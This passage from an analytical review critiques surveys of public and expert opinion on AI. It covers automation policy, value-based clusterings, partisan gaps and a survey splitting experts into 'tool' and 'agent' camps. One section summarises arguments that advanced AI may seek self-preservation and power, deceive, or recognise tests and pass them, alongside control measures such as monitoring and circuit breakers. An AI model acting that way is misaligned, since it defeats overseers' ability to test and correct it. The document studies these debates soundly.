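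Limiting immigration is also an odd response to the belief that machines replace workers, since it does not stop firms from buying software. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic losses while discounting technology's role. According to *The Coming AI Backlash*, Wu also found that when Americans heard that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade.

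Substituters lean Republican, and among Republicans in the 2023 survey, immigration restrictions averaged 4.0, ahead of retraining. (The article nevertheless says that retraining came first regardless of party.) Many Substituters may therefore want less immigration for reasons unrelated to AI. Their preference for automation taxes is more convincing evidence of a link between belief and remedy, because these taxes address the cause Substituters identify and aren't a standard Republican policy.

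Even that link is a correlation between answers in one survey. *What is Work For?* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its data on AI and political attitudes, since people who are already pessimistic or politically alienated may be quicker to see AI as a threat to their jobs. Attitude to risk could also be a common cause. Euronews (2026) describes research on about 3,000 Canadians and Americans which found that risk tolerance and risk exposure were the main drivers of the difference between men's and women's attitudes to AI at work. A cautious person might expect AI to replace workers and also prefer a policy that keeps existing jobs, without basing either view on the other.

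Here too, the classes should be tested on whether they predict the choice between delay and adaptation better than a simple score, in this case of how favourably people see AI. Research on other policy issues gives little basis for predicting the result. *When and Why Beliefs About the Causes of a Policy Problem* (2026) describes the evidence as contradictory on whether causal beliefs predict policy support.

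### Experiments that try to change the belief

If people's beliefs about causes lead them to remedies, changing those beliefs should change the remedies they support. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in March 2022 with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new technology. Some read a news story in which up to 150 employees would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Others read that some jobs would go, new ones would appear and prices could fall. The remaining participants saw tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

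Support for all eight policies in the survey was much the same whichever account people had read, and retraining was the favourite in every group. The researchers had expected people who read only about the costs to favour protecting jobs. Those people did judge the firm's decision less fair, rating it 3.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.68 among people who read the vague account of costs and benefits and 3.37 among those who saw the figures. Of the figures in the tables, prices affected the fairness ratings most. The decision scored 3.52 when prices halved and 3.19 when they stayed the same.

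So people changed their judgement of the firm without changing the remedy they wanted, which is evidence against the idea that policy preferences simply follow from beliefs. The evidence is not decisive, because every version of the story included job losses and none described a technology that only assists workers. The experiment therefore did not vary the belief that most clearly separates Complementers from Substituters. A story about one factory also might not change what a person thinks technology does to the whole economy.

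In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues describe a later experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians compared scenarios that included job displacement and lower prices. Support for AI fell when it came with job losses. This, too, shows that expected effects shape approval of AI, but not that they determine which remedy people choose.

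Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that claim in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. In the baseline group, 66% predicted that AI would reduce the number of jobs and 24% that it would increase it. Yet when people described in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs, only 37% of the whole sample gave a pessimistic answer, and 29% said they didn't know or wrote something that the researchers' software could not classify. Many people evidently predict job losses without having much of a theory of why they would happen.

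The researchers then showed most participants a statement by a fictitious politician, who predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version, and a combination of the two in the balanced version. Compared with reading nothing, the pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced statement raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

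People who want politicians to act may not support a particular policy. Of the policies offered, a robot tax is closest to what Substituters favour, and education and training are closest to what Complementers favour. The table shows, in percentage points, how support for each policy differed from support among people who read no statement.

| Country | Robot tax, after optimistic statement | Robot tax, after pessimistic statement | Training, after optimistic statement | Training, after pessimistic statement |
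|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.1 | +3.4 | +5.9 | +5.3 |
| Germany | −2.7 | −1.4 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Italy | −2.0 | +3.5 | +7.3 | +0.3 |

In all three countries, people who read the pessimistic statement were more favourable to a robot tax than those who read the optimistic one. The gap was 4.5 points in the United States, 5.5 in Italy and only 1.3 in Germany, but across the whole sample it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Support for training followed the expected pattern only in Italy, where it rose after the optimistic statement and hardly changed after the pessimistic one. In the United States, it rose after either statement. The experiment therefore supports a modest link between expecting job losses and wanting to tax machines, but offers much weaker support for the idea that expecting gains makes people favour adaptation measures such as training.

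Even the modest link may exist because readers picked up the policy directly instead of working it out from the forecast. Each statement ended with a promise that suited its forecast, with the pessimistic politician offering to protect workers and the optimistic one offering to promote AI. But the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand. They were the ones with a pessimistic theory to give up, so this result points towards a change of belief.

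Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The beliefs may have faded along with the preferences, so this does not refute the link between them. But it does mean that a single message is a poor substitute for a theory someone has held for years, and that experiments of this kind cannot easily establish how holding such a theory affects policy preferences.

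Almost 43% of the same participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about automation and AI, but about 3% of the sample did. Borwein and colleagues' four classes predict which policies people endorse in a questionnaire, but the gap between intending to sign and signing suggests that far fewer people would act to bring those policies about.

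## Whether deeper values and party loyalty sort people into AI camps

Borwein and colleagues' Substituters lean Republican, so some opinions about AI may come from loyalties and values people held long before they thought about AI. If most do, the camps in the AI debate are older social divisions under new names, and researchers should be able to identify them from those loyalties and values without asking about AI.

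### The argument from general values

The argument has three premises. The first is that people hold general worldviews, meaning settled ideas about how society should work, such as how far people should look after themselves and who should have authority. The second is that these worldviews shape how people see hazards of every kind, and the third is that AI is a hazard much like the others. If all three are true, opinions about AI should divide people into the same groups as opinions about nuclear power or climate change.

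The best-known version of the idea that values shape how people see risk is the cultural theory of risk, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) describes two values that later researchers took from the theory. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without society's help or interference. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth and political power. Researchers have used these values to explain disagreements over gun control and global warming, suggesting that values define the groups people identify with, make some hazards provoke stronger emotions than others, and bias how people process information.

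Even if all the premises are true, people may not sort into camps. If people hold their values to different degrees, those values will also affect their opinions to different degrees. Values could influence every opinion about risk while other causes account for most of the disagreement. People with the same values may also disagree about what kind of hazard AI is. One egalitarian may see it as a way for large companies to gain power, while another may see it as a replacement for prejudiced officials.

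The political scientist Philip Converse raised a more basic objection in 1964. He argued that ideology often connects ordinary citizens' opinions much less than it connects those of political elites. If so, many people have no general worldview from which an opinion about AI could follow. Flanders and Nungsari cite recent research that also finds citizens' opinions fragmented. They add that opinions become more coherent when people connect an issue with familiar social groups, when parties compete over it, or when leaders repeatedly tell followers what to think about it.

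If cultural theory explains AI camps, groups of people who share general values should differ sharply from one another in their opinions of AI. If Converse is right, each group should be almost as divided over AI as the whole public, at least until the parties take opposite sides on it.

### Groups that differ by construction

Researchers can't test these predictions with groups they built from questions about AI. If 100 imaginary people are spread evenly along a scale of concern from 1 to 100 and researchers split them in the middle, the lower half averages 25.5 and the upper half 75.5. The split accounts for 75% of the variance in concern, even though the people don't form distinct groups.

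Most of the typologies in the earlier sections are circular in the same way. Shum and Lau sorted people by how much they liked AI, so their Enthusiasts were bound to like it more than their Skeptics did. Differences in attitudes to AI between such profiles are therefore not evidence that deeper values divide people.

Circularity can also be harder to spot, for example when researchers include many kinds of question but give those about AI extra weight, or try several groupings and keep the one in which opinions of AI differ most. Flanders and Nungsari argue that a fair test has to assign everyone to a group without using questions about AI, and only then look at what each group thinks of AI. Some of their early trials used the AI question in the clustering, but the published version leaves it out.

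### Eleven profiles built without AI

Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Sweden, the United States, Nigeria and Bangladesh, with interviews that began in 2024 or 2025. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 19,389 people said good, 14,414 said bad, 4,730 had not heard of AI, and 1,963 didn't know.

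The researchers set that question aside and compared people's answers to 243 others, on subjects such as religion, family, politics, trust and personal circumstances. Software reduced the answers to ten dimensions, placing people with similar answers near one another, and then merged neighbours into larger and larger groups. The researchers compared results with 10 to 15 groups and chose the one with 11. They checked how many people in each group thought AI was good for humanity only after the groups were set.

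| Profile | Share of sample | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secular private-choice individualists | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Agentic associational traditionalists | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Faith-centered institutional mainstream | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Religious restrictive material solidarists | 18.4% | 60.3% |
| Transgression-tolerant coercive-order outliers | 5.1% | 59.0% |
| Institution-trusting civic joiners | 7.7% | 56.4% |
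| Secular moderate pluralists | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Secular cosmopolitan choice liberals | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Disadvantaged low-participation order seekers | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| Boundary-defensive localists | 4.9% | 51.1% |
| Religious social traditionalists | 8.8% | 49.1% |

The most and least favourable profiles are only 13.1 percentage points apart, so none comes close to being a camp for or against AI. Favourability also doesn't rise or fall steadily with how religious a profile is. A secular profile is the most favourable, but three religious ones are close behind, and the very secular "cosmopolitan choice liberals" are below the overall figure of 57.4%.

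Differences between the profiles account for 0.70% of the variance in individual answers, and the rest is disagreement among people with the same profile. Guessing that everybody was favourable would be right 57.4% of the time. Knowing each person's profile would change the guess only for the religious social traditionalists, and would improve accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The figure of 0.70% is low partly because even sizeable gaps between groups explain little of the variance in a yes-or-no answer. Two equally sized groups that were 49.1% and 62.2% favourable to AI would account for less than 2% of the variance, whereas groups that were 85% and 15% favourable would account for 49%. The eleven profiles are far less divided than the second pair.

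### Values predict opinions better than profiles do

People's values do help predict their opinions of AI. Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model to predict each person's answer directly from 287 survey questions. When one favourable and one unfavourable person were picked at random, the model gave the favourable person the higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. The researchers fitted a separate model for each country ten times, and this question was among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries and at least half the time in 20. The next most consistent question was among the ten best at least half the time in only five countries.

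The profiles miss much of this information because they group people by overall similarity. Two people can agree about religion, family and authority, and so share a profile, but disagree about whether technology improves life. Values therefore help to explain who likes AI, but the broad profiles don't separate people well by the value that matters most.

Optimism about science is also a fairly shallow explanation of opinions about AI. Someone asked whether technology improves the world may already be thinking about AI, and the questions on the two topics are close together in the questionnaire. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two attitudes are related but distinct, since AI raises particular concerns about surveillance, jobs and handing decisions to machines. That seems right, but a general opinion of technology is much closer to an opinion of AI than religion or individualism is.

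The link between optimism about science and favouring AI also varies by group. A standard step up in optimism went with a rise of about 17 percentage points in the chance of favouring AI among the secular cosmopolitans, but only about 5 points among the associational traditionalists. Of the three groups of countries the researchers compared, the one made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the highest share of people favourable to AI, at 65.7%, despite low optimism about science. However, many people in Egypt and Indonesia gave no opinion of AI, so that figure describes a more selected part of their populations.

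### Whether the same profiles come back

Flanders and Nungsari used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to check whether small changes in method would put people in different profiles. The index compares two groupings of the same people by counting pairs. Suppose one grouping divides six people into ABC and DEF, and the other divides them into AB and CDEF. Four pairs of people are together in both groupings: AB, DE, DF and EF.

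Some pairs would match by chance. The first grouping puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together and the second puts 7 together, so chance alone would give 6 × 7 ÷ 15, or 2.8 matches. The index divides the matches beyond chance by the largest number there could be, which it takes to be the average of 6 and 7 minus the 2.8:

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. In a group this small, moving one person is enough to lower the score to 0.32.

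The researchers produced three alternative sets of eleven profiles by changing the software's random starting point or the number of neighbours it considered. These sets had agreement scores of 0.430 to 0.678 with the main set. If all eleven profiles were the same size, and people who moved scattered evenly among the other ten, the lowest score would mean that 31% of people had changed profile, and the highest that 16% had. An earlier version, made before the researchers corrected their choice of questions, scored 0.244 against the final one. Two versions that drew 1,000 people from every country scored about 0.43.

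The profiles are therefore only moderately stable, even with the same people and almost the same method, and they are not clearly separate. A common measure of separation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the next. The 11-group solution scored 0.232, and the alternatives with 10 to 15 groups scored between 0.201 and 0.230, which gives little reason to prefer eleven. The researchers did not report solutions with fewer than ten groups, and they acknowledge that the profiles are not fixed types of people.

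This instability makes it unwise to read much into any single profile, but the main result held in the two versions with equal numbers from each country. The profiles in those versions ranged from 50.5% to 67.6% favourable, and differences between them accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Blurred boundaries would hide some of the difference between true groups, but probably not nearly all of it.

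### What one question can test

The study's data are also provisional, its 24 countries do not represent the world, and its analysis leaves out the roughly 17% of people who gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer. Flanders and Nungsari describe their work as exploratory because they tried several approaches while developing the method and did not register a plan beforehand. This casts more doubt on their findings about particular profiles than on their finding that overall sorting is weak, because searching through many analyses is more likely to produce a false difference than to hide a large real one.

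A more important limit is that people said only whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not what they believe about its future capability, extinction or regulation. The study is therefore good evidence that broad social values do not sort people into supporters and opponents of AI, but it doesn't show whether beliefs about capability, risk and regulation cluster together in ways unrelated to religion or politics.

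### Individualists, egalitarians and the cautious

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested cultural theory more directly, with surveys in April and May 2021 that included 3,524 American adults. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, and asked about AI in general and about six uses of it, from medical diagnosis to autonomous weapons.

These values mattered a good deal. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the direct links between the values and opinions of AI from their statistical model, the variance it explained fell from 26% to 11% for AI's expected benefit to society, and from 20% to 8% for support for government regulation. Part of this is close to circular, though, because the scale for scepticism about technology included "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and anyone who agrees with that is likely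 to worry about AI.

Individualists were more favourable to AI, as they tend to be towards technology generally. Egalitarians and people who dislike risk were also more favourable, even though both groups tend to be suspicious of new technologies. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements might also have contributed.

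Whatever its cause, the reversal is evidence against treating AI as one more familiar hazard. If egalitarians fear nuclear power but welcome AI, their values alone don't predict how they will respond to a technology. Researchers also need to know what egalitarians think AI will do to equality, and those opinions could have changed since 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

According to Flanders and Nungsari, *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (Veckalov and colleagues, 2023) links worldviews to attitudes towards AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing, which suggests that opinions of AI are partly a reaction to scientific innovation in general. This supports a modest version of the second premise, but it doesn't show that people fall into distinct groups. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not look for such groups. They analysed each value separately rather than the types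 formed by combining individualism with egalitarianism.

### Politics depends on the use of AI

Political loyalty might organise opinions more than abstract values do, because parties tell their supporters what positions to take. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) tested this for eight uses of AI in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report. They subtracted each person's concern about a use from the benefit that person saw in it, giving a score from −3 to 3. They then compared the scores of the most left-wing third of people with those of the most right-wing third, and the scores of the most libertarian third with those of the most authoritarian third.

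| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Assessing cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were generally more positive about AI, but the gap almost disappeared for cancer scans and driverless cars. Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on police facial recognition and less keen on driverless cars. Political outlook therefore doesn't split people into those who like AI and those who dislike it. People seem to judge each use partly by what they think of the police, the welfare system or personal choice.

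The reasons for concern fit this interpretation. On facial recognition, 63% of people on the left and 45% on the right worried about false accusations, while 24% on the left and 9% on the right worried about discrimination. These are familiar disagreements about policing, now extended to AI.

Political outlook, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education together explained only 16% of the variance even for facial recognition, and 1% for mental health chatbots. The comparison also leaves out the middle third of people on each scale, so the figures in the table describe people towards the two ends, not two halves of the public.

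People on the left and right broadly agreed on regulation. Laws and regulations would make 76% of those on the left and 70% of those on the right more comfortable with AI. Sippy and colleagues found that income and digital skills were more strongly related to this answer than politics was.

### What a politicised science looks like

Political ideology divides Americans much less over AI science than over climate science. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used American surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged whether scientists were trustworthy, competent, unbiased and careful, among other things. Ideology explained 31% of the variance in perceptions of climate science, 17% for science in general and 2% for AI science. On a five-point scale, liberals and conservatives were 1.32 points apart on climate science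 and 0.28 apart on AI.

Americans of different ideologies shared a fairly low opinion of AI scientists, who scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their lowest score concerned unintended consequences. Walter and colleagues asked about scientists, not AI's risks, so the result doesn't show how much politics shapes fear of extinction. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the divisions over climate change carry over to every new technology.

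### A party gap is not a pair of camps

By 2026, American polls showed that Democrats and Republicans differed, on average, on some questions about AI. The parties would count as camps only if most Democrats were on one side and most Republicans on the other, with few people in between, across several connected questions.

Party loyalty barely divided people's expectations of AI's effect on the country in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among Democrats, 41% expected a negative effect and 35% expected the good and bad to be equal, compared with 36% and 34% of Republicans. Across all the answers, about 93 of every 100 Democrats could be paired with a Republican who gave the same one.

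The parties are further apart on other questions. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports almost identical concern in June 2025, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The largest gap was over whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate, would have handled AI regulation better than President Trump, a question in the February and March survey covered by Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

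| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
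| Harris would have handled AI regulation better | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The 22-point gap on regulation is large, but most people in both parties chose the same answer. The gap on serious risks is better evidence of a division, since more than half of Democrats but less than half of Republicans consider the risks very serious. Even so, party is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. With equal numbers from each party, someone who guessed "very serious" for every Democrat and no Republican would be right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for someone who guessed that nobody thought so.

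The 65-point gap is mostly about Harris and Trump. In the same survey, the parties were only 24 points apart on whether government had done too little to regulate AI. The 65-point gap was also the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

Party loyalty also seems to explain a reversal in trust. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People were probably judging who was in power as much as what government could do about AI, so if a typology included this question, a change of president might look like a change in worldviews about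 AI.

Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI before the November 2026 midterms. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, a share too large to come from one party alone.

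This could change if the parties adopt opposing policies and their leaders keep repeating them, because citizens' opinions tend to become more coherent under those conditions. So far, Democrats and Republicans have sometimes moved in the same direction on AI. Between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

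## Two proposed camps among AI experts: AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Political loyalty and general values divide the public only weakly over AI. Experts know far more about the technology, so they may divide over what kind of thing it is. Field proposes two camps of experts. The "AI as controllable tool" camp thinks AI will remain software that people build, direct and switch off. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" camp thinks sufficiently capable systems will acquire drives of their own, such as self-preservation, that make them hard to control.

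### The case for each view

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of the tool view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but argue that a capable system can do catastrophic harm only if it also gains power. People who fear superintelligence mostly focus on alignment, which means making sure that a powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

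Engineers already have many ways to do this that do not depend on the system having good goals. They can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. They can also follow the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", giving a program access only to what its job requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had power. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider this an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

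Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for the agent view. AI companies are trying to build agents that plan and pursue goals across almost every kind of task. Nobody knows how to state a goal for such an agent without leaving loopholes, just as legislators can't write laws without them. Even with a perfectly stated goal, an agent may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing. Preserving itself and gaining power and resources would also help an agent achieve almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

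The argument is weakest at this last step. Even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, seizing it may not be the agent's best option, since the attempt could fail and may conflict with the agent's other goals. But the tool view has a comparable weakness, because it relies on tests to expose bad behaviour, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a test and pass it. For this reason, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

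The two views lead to conflicting remedies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which describes superhuman AI as "a second species of intelligence", calls for hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that such limits might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, which is one of the main dangers if AI is an ordinary technology. Making AI widely available would reduce that danger but could release an uncontrollable system.

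### Experts who fit neither camp

Bengio and colleagues fear AI agents and propose a tool as a remedy. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and could check the actions that agents propose. The researchers think developers' choices partly determine whether AI becomes a tool or an agent.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) fears extinction, but his argument does not rely on the agent view. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would give people raw power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. A perfectly obedient system could still help someone make a devastating weapon. Nielsen therefore worries that much work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

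Other experts see tools and agents as successive stages. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected AI to progress from helping programmers to conducting research on its own. The interviewees disagreed more about how hard this would be. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

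### Field's survey of 111 experts

For the original two-camp study, Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship under which Field did the study.

Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had used the language model Claude to extract common objections and counterarguments from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine as statements. For six of the statements, the table shows the overall share of respondents who agreed and the average rating in each occupation.

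| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
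| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers. The published percentages for occupation are consistent with a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, but not with a total of 111. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The industry averages are similarly consistent with 14 people.

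The safety researchers differed greatly from the others on the off switch and on whether risks are overstated. But they averaged only about a third of a point higher on self-preservation, the central belief in the agent view. Industry respondents also don't fully fit the camps. They were the most likely to think risks are overstated, but they disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time.

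### Whether the answers form two camps

Field's evidence for two worldviews is a network diagram in which lines join statements whose answers have a correlation of at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. If 200 people split evenly on each of two statements and their answers correlated at 0.25, then 125 of them would give matching answers, compared with 100 by chance. Field also chose the five statements in the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, which made the network look more tightly connected than the full set of nine would have.

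The appendix plots pairs of answers against one another and compares people who want AGI at different speeds. Those who would never build it averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, compared with 3.4 among those who want it soon. These results don't show that experts form two camps, because correlations like these would also appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale of concern. Field never assigns individuals to camps or counts how many belong to each.

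The overall percentages show that some people held beliefs from both lists. Field treats "risks are overstated" as a tool belief (43% agreed) and "researchers should be concerned" as an agent belief (77% agreed), so at least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. These answers are consistent, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still consider it worth researchers' attention. By the same reasoning, at least 14% thought future AIs would be tools without goals but still wanted researchers to be concerned.

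Some written answers also fall outside the two camps. One respondent expected catastrophe from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world, and thought it was a misconception that the risk comes from rogue AI.

The sample is too small for latent class analysis, the obvious way to look for groups, to work well. With nine five-point items, a two-class model has 73 parameters, or roughly two for every three respondents. Reducing each answer to "agree" or "don't agree" would cut this to 19 but would lose the difference between mild and strong opinions.

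Recruitment also strengthened the correlations. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship devoted to AI safety, and they gave extreme answers on two of the five statements in the diagram. Even if answers about the off switch and about overstated risks were unrelated among the seven safety researchers and among everyone else, the gap between the two groups would still produce a correlation of about 0.13 across all 86 people, roughly half of what Field required to draw a line in the diagram.

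People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply, as Field acknowledges. Recruitment can make an enormous difference to this kind of result. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at a median of around 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5%. Other researchers have surveyed far more experts than Field did, including the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a University College London survey that Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

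Later writers have nevertheless treated the camps as established. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field for identifying "two polarized camps" of experts, one giving a low probability of doom and the other a high one. Field did not ask for a probability in any of the nine statements.

### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The abstract mistakenly reports 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of the term, and more if any of the 63% had.

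People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the evidence is weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. The 15% figure represents three or four people. Judging by their average of 1.29, none of the seven safety researchers agreed with the off-switch statement. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the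 15% to between 20% and 25%.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, and would worry more if they did. This is plausible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety. Joining a safety fellowship could increase both familiarity and concern. The survey measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

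Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea behind it. At least 14% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though they had never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" or barely knew it. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, discuss deceptive alignment and the paperclip thought experiment in detail but still regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Teaching experts the vocabulary of AI safety might therefore settle fewer disagreements than Field hopes.

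### What the readings changed

An experiment in the same survey could have helped show whether learning the arguments causes concern. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings about technology: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk.

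Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but very different readings had similar effects on their beliefs. Field takes this resistance to changing their views as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews".

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. With groups of that size, final ratings of whether risks are overstated would have to differ between groups by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Few experts would change their ratings that much after five minutes of reading, whether or not they had a coherent worldview. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but could still easily have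 missed a modest effect.

About 22% of Field's sample dropped out before the final third, and those who left may also have differed from those who stayed. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, 95% of those who began reached the last question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some of Field's respondents may have left because they disliked the subject, which would have removed some of the strongest sceptics from the experiment.

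### Five segments of AI scientists

In a University of Wisconsin–Madison dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) looked directly for groups of people. Bao emailed 29,655 people at American institutions who had written AI papers, in March and April 2022. About 8% responded, and the analysis covers 2,199 of them, roughly 20 times as many people as Field surveyed.

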